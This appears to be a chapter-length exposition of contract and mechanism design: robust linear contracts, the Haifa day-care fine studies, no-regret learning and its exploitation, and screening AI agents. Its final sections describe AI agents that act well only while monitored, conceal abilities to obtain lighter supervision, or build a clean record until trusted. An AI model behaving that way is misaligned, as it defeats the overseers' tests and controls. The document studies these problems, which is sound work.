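Economists call this a hidden-action problem, or moral hazard. The agent chooses how to do a job, and some ways take more effort than others. The designer, called the principal here, sees only the result, which depends partly on the agent's choice and partly on luck. She can't pay for effort, so her contract, unlike the contracts between components, which involve no payment, is a rule w(y) that sets the agent's pay for each result y.

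### The textbook contract

Suppose the owner of an orchard hires a firm to run it for a season. The harvest will be worth 0, 100 or 200, in thousands of euros. Careful work costs the firm 25 and careless work costs nothing. The owner knows the chances of each harvest.

| Harvest | Careful work | Careless work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 30% |
| 200 | 10% | 10% |

The average harvest is 100 with careful work and 50 with careless work.

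*Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) sets out the standard solution, which goes back to Holmström's work in the 1970s. If the agent dislikes risk, its pay for result y should rise with 1 − f(y|L)/f(y|H), where f(y|L) and f(y|H) are the probabilities of y under low and high effort. The designer therefore pays most for the results that are the best evidence of high effort, even if other results are worth more to her.

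If neither side minds risk and the firm's pay can't be negative, the rule puts all the pay on one harvest. A harvest of 100 is the best evidence of careful work, so the owner pays 50 for it and nothing for any other. Careful work then earns the firm 0.8 × 50 − 25 = 15, and careless work earns it 0.3 × 50 = 15. If the firm breaks this tie in the owner's favour, it works carefully and she gets 100 − 40 = 60 on average. Paying for a harvest of 200 would cost her money without affecting the firm's choice, since that harvest is equally likely either way.

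This contract fails if the table is slightly wrong. If careless work produces a harvest of 100 with probability 40 percent instead of 30, and nothing with probability 50 percent, the firm earns 20 by being careless and 15 by being careful. The owner ends up with 40 instead of 60. The firm may also have options that aren't in the table. If there is a crop of 200 on the trees, it could let half rot and collect the bonus, which would leave the owner with 50 instead of 200.

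Carroll points out that real performance contracts don't contain likelihood ratios. Many pay a fixed share of output, or a bonus for output above some threshold, across settings with very different probabilities.

### A guarantee from one known option

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) asked what a designer can guarantee if she knows only some of the agent's options. Suppose the orchard owner is sure that the firm could work carefully, with an expected harvest of E = 100 at a cost of c = 25. The firm may have any number of other options, and she doesn't know what they are or how likely they are. She judges a contract by the lowest expected profit it could bring her.

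She offers the firm a share s of the harvest. Her guarantee follows from the firm's own choice.

1. The firm could work carefully and expect to gain sE − c. If it chooses some other option, with expected harvest E′ and cost c′, that option must be at least as good for it, so sE′ − c′ ≥ sE − c.
2. Since c′ can't be negative, sE′ ≥ sE − c. Dividing by s gives E′ ≥ E − c/s.
3. The owner keeps the rest of the harvest, so she expects at least (1 − s)(E − c/s).

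With a share of one half, careful work would earn the firm 50 − 25 = 25. Any option it prefers must therefore have an expected harvest of at least 50, of which the owner keeps at least 25. She can't be sure of more, because the firm would choose an option that costs nothing and yields slightly more than 50 on average, and it might have one.

The table shows the guarantee for other shares.

| Firm's share | Lowest expected harvest | Owner's guarantee | Owner's profit if the firm works carefully |
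|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 16.7 | 11.7 | 70 |
| 0.40 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 58.3 | 23.3 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 25 |

A larger share rules out more bad options but leaves the owner with less of the harvest. To find the best share, write the guarantee as E + c − sE − c/s. Its slope is −E + c/s², which is zero at s = √(c/E). Substituting this share gives a guarantee of

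E + c − 2√(cE) = (√E − √c)².

With E = 100 and c = 25, the share is one half and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25.

If the owner knows of several options, she calculates √E − √c for each and bases the contract on the one with the highest result. Suppose she also knows that the firm could do light maintenance at a cost of 4, for an expected harvest of 64. This creates less total value than careful work (60 compared with 75), but a contract based on it guarantees her (8 − 2)² = 36, because the low cost lets her make it attractive to the firm by giving up only a quarter of the harvest.

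### Why a fixed share gives the best guarantee

The bonus of 50 for a harvest of 100 also guarantees the owner at least 15 on average. Careful work earns the firm 15 under this contract, so any other option it chooses must pay it at least 15 on average. The owner keeps 50 and pays 50 when the harvest is 100, and keeps 200 and pays nothing when it is 200. She always keeps at least as much as she pays, so she also averages at least 15. This contract can't guarantee her more, because the firm might have a free option that yields 100 slightly more than 30 percent of the time and otherwise nothing.

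With a half share, the owner again keeps at least as much as she pays. But this contract also pays the firm for a harvest of 200, so the firm earns 25 instead of 15 from careful work, which raises the owner's guarantee.

Carroll's proof improves any other contract in the same way. If a contract w guarantees the designer a profit, there are normally numbers κ and λ, with λ above zero, such that

y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y) for every result y,

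and her guarantee is κ plus λ times what the agent can be sure of earning. For the bonus contract, κ is 0 and λ is 1. Now replace w with the contract that turns this inequality into an equality:

w′(y) = (y − κ)/(1 + λ).

The new contract is a share of output plus a constant. It pays at least as much as w for every result, so the amount the agent can be sure of earning doesn't fall, and neither does the designer's guarantee. The designer can drop the constant because it doesn't affect what the agent chooses.

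A fixed share is best only in the worst case. If the owner's original table is right, she gets 50 from the half share and 60 from the bonus. If careless work yields 100 with probability 40 percent, she gets 30 from the half share and 40 from the bonus. The half share does better when the firm has an option like the free one that yields 100 slightly more than 30 percent of the time. The firm takes that option under the bonus contract, which leaves the owner with 15, but works carefully under the half share, which leaves her with 50.

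Hurwicz and Shapiro defended sharing by its worst case before Carroll did. In 1978 they found that a linear contract was best under a different criterion. According to Carroll, they measured the designer's profit as a fraction of the largest joint gain available, and assumed that the cost of effort grows with the square of effort.

A simple example shows how this can lead to an equal split. Suppose producing output a costs the agent a²/(2k), and the designer doesn't know k. If the agent gets a share s of the output, it produces sk, and the designer keeps s(1 − s)k. The largest possible joint gain is k/2, so she gets a fraction 2s(1 − s) of that gain whatever k is. Among fixed shares, s = ½ gives her the largest fraction, which is one half.

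Carroll also shows that letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts doesn't improve the guarantee. Drawing the contract at random does improve it, according to *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022). Whenever the best single contract gives the agent a positive share, the owner can do strictly better by randomising over several shares. This works because no set of options is the worst one for every share. For example, a free option with an expected harvest of 50 is the worst case when the agent gets half, but if the draw gave the agent nothing, the owner would keep all 50. The improvement matters only if the owner judges the contract by her average payoff across the random draws.

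### What the guarantee assumes

The limit on payments matters because, if the firm could bear losses, the owner could sell it the season's harvest in advance for 75. She would have her 75 whatever the firm then did, and the firm would break even on average if it worked carefully. But if it lost the crop, it would lose the 75 it had paid, and many agents can't or won't take that risk.

Step 2 of the derivation also assumes that the firm gains nothing from any option beyond its payment. If the firm could gain up to d by using the orchard for some private purpose, c′ could be as low as −d and the best guarantee would fall to (√E − √(c + d))². The guarantee is 16 when d = 11 and zero when d = 75. Carroll therefore warns against applying the model where the agent might be able to steal the entire output.

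The guarantee depends above all on the agent choosing the option with the highest expected pay minus cost. To do that, the agent has to know its options, judge their chances correctly, and care about nothing besides pay and cost. Small mistakes do limited damage. If the firm's choice earns it at most m less than its best option would, then sE′ ≥ sE − c − m, and the owner's guarantee falls by at most m(1 − s)/s, which equals m when s is one half. But if the firm might do anything, including ruining the crop on purpose, the owner can count only on (1 − s)y, which is at least zero as long as the harvest can't have a negative value. If the firm could also burn down her barn, her payoff could fall below zero, because she would have to pay for the barn and couldn't charge the firm for it.

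### When the measured result leaves something out

In Carroll's model, the owner pays for exactly what she wants. In 1991, Holmström and Milgrom studied what happens when an agent has several tasks and the designer can measure only some of the results.

Suppose the orchard owner can measure this year's harvest but not the condition of the trees, which affects later harvests. The firm will work 40 hours a week for a flat fee and doesn't mind how it divides those hours.

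| Hours a week on the trees | Harvest | Change in the trees' value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −60 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 20 | 70 | +10 | 80 |

For a flat fee, the firm will spend 10 hours on the trees if the owner asks it to, and the total is 90. If she offers even 1 percent of the harvest on top, the firm does better by neglecting the trees. The harvest rises to 100, so the contract appears to be working, but the total drops to 40. With a half share, the owner would keep 50 of the harvest and lose 60 on the trees, which puts her below the floor of zero.

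The owner can solve the problem by having someone value the trees at the end of the season and paying the firm a share of the total. If nobody can value them, she may do better with the flat fee, even though it gives the firm no reason to work harder than it already would. A share of the harvest would have to lead to extra work worth at least 50 to make up for the damage to the trees. Holmström and Milgrom also considered putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. For example, the owner could pay one firm by the harvest and another a flat fee to look after the trees.

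### Fines for late parents

A contract can also fail because the payment changes how people see what they are doing. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested a fine in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when parents were late. The parents' contract gave the closing time but mentioned no penalty.

The study ran for 20 weeks in 1998. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded late pick-ups. Six of the ten centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. These centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and the other four never had one. At the time, a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the centres' monthly fee was 1,400 shekels.

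| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres with the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness roughly doubled over a few weeks after a 10-shekel fine was introduced, and it stayed high after the fine was removed. In the simplest model of a fine, a parent is late when the extra time is worth more than the penalty, so raising the penalty from zero to 10 shekels can only reduce lateness.

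Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and concluded that they couldn't tell from their data which was right. One is that parents learned from the fine how lenient the manager was. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have feared something worse, such as losing the child's place. Once the manager responded with a 10-shekel fine, she seemed unlikely to do anything more severe, and cancelling the fine didn't make her seem any stricter. This explanation works even if parents are entirely selfish and rational.

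The other explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse. Once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked, and they still thought of it as a service after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini admitted that this explanation needed three norms to account for three facts. They found some support in another experiment, in which people answered 50 questions from an intelligence test for a flat fee. Those promised an extra 0.10 shekels for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra.

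If the fine gave parents information, a designer can still use a model of self-interested agents, as long as it includes what they will infer from the contract. If the fine removed their guilt, the contract changed the cost of being late, and Carroll's derivation would no longer apply because it compares options whose costs are the same under every contract.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted in an October 2005 post on Econlib, found it hard to believe that the experiment had taken place as described. He objected that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he wasn't allowed to talk to the teachers.

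In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks, with some changes Rubinstein had suggested. They recorded each family's lateness and got the managers' permission for him to call them. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before.

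Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, got the opposite result by surveying people online about how they would behave in the day-care situation. The fine reduced the lateness people anticipated, and the effect disappeared when the fine was removed. They also found little sign of either explanation in the reasons people gave. But people may not predict their own lateness very well, and the researchers acknowledge that a survey isn't a field experiment.

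A real fine did reduce lateness in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups at the town's 32 children's centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced penalties. They point to three differences from Haifa. The town consulted parents while designing the scheme, and it justified the penalties by the trouble lateness caused the staff. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

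These differences fit both explanations of the Haifa result. The threat of exclusion meant parents had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen, and the appeal to the staff's situation may have kept the norm alive. The town introduced all of this at once in every centre, so the figures can't show which part reduced lateness or how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

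## Behavioural assumptions that can be tested from the record of play

The orchard owner's guarantee depended on the firm choosing whichever option earned it the most. She can't see how the firm chooses, but if they deal with each other many times, she may be able to check afterwards how good its choices were. The usual measure is regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by following a specified alternative. Calculating it requires only the agent's actions and the payoffs of the actions open to it, so the calculation is the same for a program, a committee or a person tossing coins.

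### Two kinds of regret

Suppose a food van goes to either the beach or the town each day.

| Day | Van's choice | Beach would pay | Town would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beach | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | Beach | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | Town | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | Town | 2 | 3 |

The van earned 2 + 5 + 1 + 3 = 11. External regret compares this total with what the best single action would have earned if repeated in every round. Over the four days, the van would have earned 14 at the beach or 13 in the town, so its external regret is 3, or 0.75 a day.

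Swap regret, also called internal regret, allows a separate replacement for each action. On the days the van went to the beach, it earned a total of 7 and would have earned 9 in town. On the days it went to town, it earned 4 and would have earned 7 at the beach. Making both swaps would have added 2 + 3 = 5 over the four days, so the swap regret is 1.25 a day.

In general, let uᵢ(a) be the payoff of action a in round i, and aᵢ the action the agent took. Over n rounds,

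external regret = (1/n) [maxₐ Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ)],

swap regret = (1/n) [max_f Σᵢ uᵢ(f(aᵢ)) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ)],

where f is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action. Since f may assign the same replacement to all of them, swap regret is never smaller than external regret. Neither measure expects the agent to foresee each day's payoffs, which would have earned the van 19.

The designer needs to know what the other actions would have paid. An auctioneer can work this out from the recorded bids and her own rules, but the van's owner doesn't know what it would have earned elsewhere. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a method he can use to estimate this if the van's location is chosen at random with known probabilities. He divides each day's earnings at the beach by the probability of going there, and enters zero for the other days. If the van goes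 to the beach a quarter of the time and earns 5 there each day, he enters 20 on those days, and the average over all days is 5.

An agent can achieve low regret without knowing anything about its environment in advance. One method, exponential weights, gives each action a weight that grows with the action's past payoffs and picks actions at random in proportion to these weights. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected external regret after n rounds is at most 2√(ln k / n), which is 0.03 for 10 actions and 10,000 rounds. The randomness is essential, because an opponent who could predict each action could hold its payoff to zero. Low swap regret takes longer to achieve. According to Hartline, the best version of a standard method has a bound of 2√(k ln k / n), or about 0.10 in the same example.

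Low regret is therefore a more modest requirement than equilibrium play. No known method finds a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in reasonable time, and computer scientists have good reason to think that no such method exists.

### What low regret guarantees in auctions

Suppose the agents who value a painting at 10, 7 and 4 bid for a similar one every week in a first-price auction. They don't know each other's values, and their bids may never converge. If each agent has low external regret, the paintings still won't go too often to agents who value them little.

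1. The agent with value 10 could have bid 5 every week. If the winning bid in some week was p, this would have gained it at least 5 − p, since it would either have won and gained 5, or lost because p was at least 5.
2. If this agent has no regret, its average gain is therefore at least 5 minus the average price. The other two agents gain at least zero on average, since they could have bid zero.
3. The agents' gains plus the auctioneer's revenue equal the value of the paintings to their winners, called welfare. Adding them up cancels the price, so average welfare is at least 5, or half the maximum.

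The bound is higher if the first agent's alternative is a random bid b between 0 and 6.32, with probability density 1/(10 − b). A winning bid of b gains 10 − b, which cancels the density, so the average gain against a price of p is 6.32 − p, or zero if p is higher than 6.32. An agent with no regret towards any fixed bid also has none towards a random mixture of fixed bids. Average welfare is therefore at least 6.32, which is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the maximum. If each of the three agents has a regret of r, the bound falls by 3r.

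According to *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden observed in 2009 that many proofs about selfish behaviour followed a common template, which he called smoothness. In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015), Roughgarden worried that welfare bounds for a Nash equilibrium mean little if the players never reach one. Bounds proved with his template also hold for players who only keep their regret low.

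Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos adapted the idea to auctions in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012). A mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth if each agent has an alternative action that doesn't depend on what the others actually do, and these alternatives satisfy

total gain from the alternatives ≥ λ × (maximum welfare) − μ × (revenue)

for every combination of actions. Agents with vanishing regret then reach at least a fraction λ/max(1, μ) of the maximum welfare. The first-price auction has λ = 1 − 1/e and μ = 1. An auction in which losers also pay their bids has λ = ½ and μ = 1, so its bound is one half.

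The 63 percent bound also holds when many different items are sold at once, each in its own first-price auction. Each agent's results are now compared with what it would have gained by bidding only on the items it would receive in the best allocation. The agent doesn't have to know which items those are, because low regret means that no fixed combination of bids would have done much better.

This extension requires the agents' valuations to be fractionally subadditive. That means each agent values a bundle at its highest total across one or more price lists for the items. A traveller who needs one hotel room has such a valuation, because a bundle of rooms is worth as much to her as the best room in it. The valuation of someone buying a left shoe and a right shoe separately is not fractionally subadditive, because each shoe is worthless without the other.

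*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives an example showing that the bound can't be improved. Two agents each want one of two items, value either at 1, and may bid on only one. In one equilibrium, each picks an item at random. Half the time they pick the same one and the other goes unsold, so average welfare is 1.5 out of a possible 2. With n agents and n items, average welfare falls towards 63 percent of the maximum as n grows.

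The bound requires every agent to have low regret. If a faulty agent with no use for paintings bids 11 every week, the others lose every auction and have no regret, but welfare is zero. Low regret is also hard to achieve with many items. With 100 possible bids on each of 10 items, an agent that used exponential weights in the obvious way would have to track 10²⁰ combinations of bids.

### Designing for an agent that learns

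In the auction, low regret replaced the assumption that agents forecast each other correctly. It can also replace the assumption that the designer and the agent share the same beliefs. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, studied a designer who deals with one agent over many rounds. In each round:

1. The designer announces a policy.
2. The agent sees the policy and chooses a response.
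3. Both learn the state of the world, which affects their payoffs.

The states may follow any sequence. The designer wants to do nearly as well as the best single policy would have done in hindsight, given how the agent would have responded to it.

In one example, a drug company designs clinical trials to persuade a regulator. The regulator wants to approve good drugs and reject bad ones, while the company wants as many approvals as possible. Suppose both know that 100 of the next 300 drugs are good. Without trials, the regulator rejects everything. A perfectly accurate trial leads to 100 approvals. The company does best with a trial that passes every good drug and half the bad ones. Half of the 200 drugs that pass are then good, so the regulator might as well approve them all.

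If nobody knows how many drugs will be good, both sides have to learn from experience, and assuming only that the regulator has low regret isn't enough to protect the company. Suppose the company can run only uninformative trials, in city A or city B, but the regulator has its own data and recognises every good drug. If the first trial is in city A, the regulator approves exactly the good drugs from then on. If it is in city B, the regulator rejects everything. Rejecting everything is right 200 times out of 300, and no fixed response would be right more often, so the regulator has no external regret. It has no swap regret either. Yet the company has lost 100 approvals through a choice whose effect it couldn't have known. Camara and colleagues proved that, whatever mechanism the company uses, some regulator with vanishing external regret and some sequence of drugs leave the company with regret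 that doesn't vanish.

The regulator can do this because it has more information than it needs to avoid regret. Camara and colleagues therefore introduced counterfactual internal regret, which sets a higher standard for agents with more information. The agent's alternatives may now depend on the current policy, its actual response, and the responses it would have made if the designer had used each single policy throughout. In the example, the regulator would have approved exactly the good drugs if the company had always used city A. This shows that it can recognise them, so it should have approved them after a trial in city B too. Its counterfactual internal regret is 100 mistakes in 300 drugs, or one third.

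If this regret is low, the company can use a simple mechanism that forecasts each drug's quality from past drugs and treats the forecast as if the regulator shared it. The mechanism then picks the trial that works best in the worst case, assuming that the regulator's response may fall short of its best response by up to a tolerance η. For example, the company could pass 40 percent of the bad drugs instead of half. Only 180 drugs then pass, but the regulator has a definite reason to approve them.

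Let ρ be the agent's counterfactual internal regret and g the error in the forecasts. If the agent knows no more than the designer, and the game meets some technical conditions, the designer's regret is at most a constant times

η + (ρ + g)/η.

If ρ and g both vanish over time, the designer can shrink η more slowly, and her regret vanishes too. Camara and colleagues count an agent as uninformed if its external regret isn't negative, meaning it does no better than the best use of public information. If the agent may know more than the designer, the bound has an extra term that doesn't vanish, equal to the difference between her best possible payoffs under the most and the least favourable information the agent might have.

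The designer sets her policies without looking at the agent's past responses. The agent therefore can't get better policies later by behaving differently now, so low regret is consistent with its long-term interest.

Convergence may be very slow. With two states and the best choice of settings, the bound on g falls roughly as T^(−1/12), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 4,000 times as many rounds. The designer also can't verify from the record of play that counterfactual internal regret is low, because it depends on how the agent would have responded to policies it never faced. She could measure those responses only if she could restart the agent and run it again, as she might with a program.

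### How a designer can exploit a learner

Low external regret protects the agent less than it seems to. Suppose a buyer values an item at €1 half the time, €2 a quarter of the time and €4 a quarter of the time. A seller with a fixed price can earn at most €1 a round on average, whether she charges €1, €2 or €4.

Suppose the buyer is a mean-based learner. For each value, it almost always chooses the action that has earned it the most in total so far, as exponential weights and similar methods do. In the first 600 of 1,200 rounds, the seller gives the item away for free whenever the buyer bids, and in the last 600 the seller charges €4.

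- When its value is €4, the buyer keeps buying, since it loses nothing by doing so.
- When its value is €2, the buyer gains €2 each time in the first half and loses €2 each time in the second. Its total stays above zero until the end, so it keeps buying.
- When its value is €1, the buyer gains €1 each time in the first half and then loses €3 each time, so it stops after about 200 rounds at the higher price.

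The seller collects about €1,600, or €1.33 a round. The buyer has no external regret, because for each value it could not have earned more by always buying or by always staying out.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Mark Braverman and colleagues, 2017) proves that a seller who offers more options can take nearly all of the buyer's surplus, which would give her close to €2 a round here. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this to several buyers. The seller doesn't need to know which mean-based method the buyers use.

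The buyer could protect itself with a more demanding comparison. When its value was €2, it would have done better to act as it did at €1 and stop about 200 rounds after the price rose. In games where the payoffs don't vary like this, low swap regret is enough. Hartline illustrates this with a game from a 2019 paper by Deng, Schneider and Sivan. In the version below, the first number in each cell is the designer's payoff and the second is the agent's.

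| Designer's action | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Middle | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the designer commits to one fixed, possibly random, way of playing and the agent makes its best reply, she can't earn more than zero. But suppose she plays Up for 100 rounds and then Down for 100. A mean-based agent plays Left until Left's total payoff has fallen from 10 back to zero, ten rounds after the change. It then plays Right for the last 90 rounds, earning the designer 2 a round. The agent ends with a total of zero, and no single action would have earned more, so its external regret is zero. But Middle would have earned the agent 1 in each of the 90 rounds it played Right, so its swap regret is 90/200 = 0.45 a round.

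If an agent has no swap regret, each action it uses is a best reply to the designer's average behaviour in the rounds where it uses that action. The designer therefore can't earn more in those rounds than by committing to that average behaviour throughout. If the agent has a small swap regret of r, the designer can earn at most Cr more per round, where the constant C depends on the game. Hartline warns that C can be very large. In one of his examples, an agent that forgoes only a cent a round can give the designer a euro.

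Contracts can exploit a learner in the same way. Suppose the orchard owner now makes weekly contracts, and the firm can work carefully (harvest 100, cost 25), do light maintenance (harvest 64, cost 4) or do nothing. If the firm's share is fixed, the owner does best by giving it one sixteenth of the harvest, which just covers the cost of light maintenance and leaves her 60 a week. If she instead gave the firm the whole harvest for 21 weeks and then paid it nothing, a mean-based firm would work carefully for another 15 weeks and do light maintenance for 300 more before its past gains ran out. The owner would average 20,700/336 = 61.6 a week.

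*No Coin Left Behind* (2026) reviews recent work on such strategies. In contracts, as in auctions, a designer who can predict how the agent learns can often earn substantially more per round than with any fixed policy, however long they play. Lin and Chen (2025) reduced the repeated problem to a single round in which the agent's reply is only approximately best. This reduction bounds the designer's payoff in terms of the agent's regret or swap regret.

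*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that low swap regret also stops an agent from persisting with an action that is always worse than some other action, if the differences in payoff aren't too small. But low swap regret doesn't protect agents as a group from manipulation. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a game in which two learners each want to match a third player's choice, and the third player wants them to differ from each other. The third player can manipulate the learners jointly even if both use a standard method that guarantees vanishing swap regret.

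### Measuring regret in advertising auctions

A designer who wants to measure bidders' regret usually doesn't know what they think the items are worth. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) dealt with this in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* by estimating value and regret together, using data from Bing's search advertising auctions.

Suppose an advertiser changed its bid many times during a week. The auctioneer calculates that a fixed lower bid would have brought 10 fewer clicks and saved €30, while a fixed higher bid would have brought 20 more clicks for an extra €50. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth at least €3 to it, or the lower bid would have been better, and at most €2.50, or the higher bid would have been better. No value satisfies both conditions. If the auctioneer allows a total regret of R, the value must be at least 3 − R/10 and at most 2.50 + R/20. The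 smallest regret for which such a value exists is about €3.33, with a value of about €2.67 per click. The full method repeats this comparison for every possible bid.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine accounts from one industry over one week. They chose accounts whose bids changed often, up to several times an hour, and so were probably set by software. Each account had many listings, each an advertisement paired with a search term. In a typical account, about 30 percent of the listings were consistent with almost no regret. The regret of the rest was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Bids averaged about 60 percent of the estimated value.

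The assumption of almost no regret therefore fit fewer than a third of the listings. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the software was still learning how to bid on many of the others. The results may also understate the true regret, because the method picks whichever value per click gives the advertiser the lowest regret. It also assumes that a click was worth the same all week, so a change in its value could look like a bidding mistake.

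Hartline describes a related test that he and his colleagues developed for regulators to check sellers' prices. It passes sellers whose swap regret is below a chosen limit and fails those whose swap regret is more than twice the limit, with a small chance of error. Halving the limit requires about four times as many rounds. The seller must also try every price now and then so the regulator can estimate what other prices would have earned. If the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs, the test can pass a seller that it should fail. In one simulation, prices that were too high looked competitive because they would have been right for a seller with higher costs.

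### Low regret and future behaviour

Even if the designer measures regret perfectly, she can measure it only over the rounds she has observed. An agent that follows exponential weights will keep its regret low in future rounds, but she can't tell from the record whether an agent follows such a rule or has only happened to behave that way so far.

Averages also hide rare events. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an agent that does well in 999 rounds and makes the worst possible choice in the next adds at most 0.001 to its average regret. The designer could lose far more in that round, because regret measures only what the agent loses. If the firm runs the orchard well for 99 weeks and sells the owner's tractor in the hundredth, the theft adds nothing to its regret, and counting the money from the tractor would make its choices look better.

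Suppose an agent wants the tractor from the start and knows that the owner will hand over the keys after 99 good weeks. It will run the orchard well to get the keys, and its record until then will be the same as that of a firm that only wants its share of the harvest.

The test can also fail an agent that is acting sensibly. Suppose a seller offers an item in each of 100 rounds to a buyer who values it at 7. The buyer refuses to pay 6 in the first ten rounds, so the seller lowers the price to 3 for the other 90, and the buyer gains 360. Regret is calculated with the seller's prices held fixed, and buying in every round at those prices would have gained 370. The buyer therefore has a regret of 10, although it would have gained only 100 if it had accepted the price of 6 and the seller had never lowered it.

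The designer can avoid this by setting prices without regard to the buyer's past choices, as Camara and colleagues do with policies. But she can't protect the tractor this way, because if she ignores the firm's past behaviour, she must hand over the keys in the first week or never. If she uses the record to decide when to hand them over, a firm that wants the tractor has a reason to keep its regret low until then.

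## Screening AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown

Before handing over the keys to her tractor, the orchard owner could also test the firm or ask about its plans, but a firm that wants the tractor will choose its answers to get it. Economists call this a screening problem. The designer offers terms that depend on what an agent says or shows about itself, and tries to set them so that different types of agent have a reason to reveal their type.

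Companies face the same problem when they test an AI system and use the results to decide what it may do. The fullest attempt to treat this as mechanism design is by Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. In their model, an agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can carry out, its beliefs about the state of the world, and how good its later information will be. The designer knows none of these. Events unfold in this order:

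1. The agent makes a report about its type.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan and attaches a reward to each action. It can also forbid actions.
3. The agent privately learns something about the state of the world.
4. The agent acts.

A report can be a test score, an answer in an interview, a request for permission or the agent's record during a trial period. The agent doesn't have to understand that its report matters. If a company retrains or removes every agent it catches misbehaving, the agents that misbehave only when nobody is monitoring them will remain, whether or not they planned it.

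Because the agent acts after reporting, the rules must secure both honesty and obedience, as in Myerson's plans with a mediator. They must make honesty followed by obedience at least as good for the agent as any combination of lying and disobeying. If they secured honesty and obedience only separately, a capable agent could still pretend to be weak, receive the relaxed supervision meant for weak agents, and then do something no weak agent could do.

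### Ability can be concealed but not counterfeited

A program that can write working software can also submit broken software, but a program that can't write working software can't pass the test. Bergemann and colleagues describe this asymmetry with a verification order, an idea from 1986 work by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont. The order lists which types each type can pass as. Every type can pass as itself, and if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C.

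The last requirement preserves the revelation principle. Suppose experts could pass as competent agents and competent agents could pass as beginners, but experts couldn't pass as beginners. In some mechanism, competent agents might all claim to be beginners to get better terms that experts can't reach. A direct mechanism would have to give those terms to anyone who reports being competent, so experts could get them by claiming competence. The requirement rules out such gaps, so any lie available in the direct mechanism was already available in the original one, and the usual simulation argument works. The designer can therefore consider only mechanisms in which the agent reports its type, receives recommendations only for actions that type can perform, and does best by reporting honestly and following the recommendations.

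The assumption about ability is mild by the standards of the field, but it can fail, because an agent that has seen the test questions in advance can appear more capable than it is.

### What rewards can and can't support

Bergemann and colleagues then work out which policies the designer can achieve with rewards that depend on the report and the action but not on the state of the world. They give two conditions, one for obedience and one for honesty.

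Obedience concerns what an agent does with information that arrives after its report. Suppose a program learns whether a software update is safe, and the designer wants it to release safe updates and hold back faulty ones. She can reward releasing or holding back, but the reward can't depend on whether the update was safe. Such a reward can produce the behavior she wants only if the program itself gains at least as much from releasing a safe update as from releasing a faulty one. If it gains more from releasing faulty updates, any reward that makes it hold those back also makes it hold back the safe ones. With more than two possible pieces of information, the condition applies to every cycle of them. If the agent responds to each piece in a cycle with the action meant for the next, and to the last with the action meant for the first, its own total gain compared with following the designer's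 plan must not be positive.

The same condition must hold across types for agents to report their types honestly. Suppose the designer wants program A to have wide access to a company's files and program B to have narrow access. Wide access is worth 2 more than narrow access to A, and 6 more to B. B will accept narrow access only if it comes with a reward of at least 6, but A will also choose narrow access if the reward is above 2, so no reward works. The designer can tell this from the cycle condition without trying every reward. If the programs swapped places, A would lose 2 and B would gain 6, for a total gain of 4, which violates the condition. If she instead wanted B to have wide access and A to have narrow access, a swap would mean a total loss of 4, and any reward between 2 and 6 would work.

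In the general version, the gain from each lie includes whatever the agent could earn by disobeying afterwards. The condition also excludes lies that the verification order rules out. If B can't pass a test that A passes, only A can pose as B, and the designer doesn't need a reward. If B can pose as A but A can't pose as B, she can pay B 6 for accepting narrow access, since A can't claim the money. One-way imitation therefore helps a great deal when the designer can use rewards freely, but less when she can only grant or refuse permissions.

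### When a test of ability is worth running

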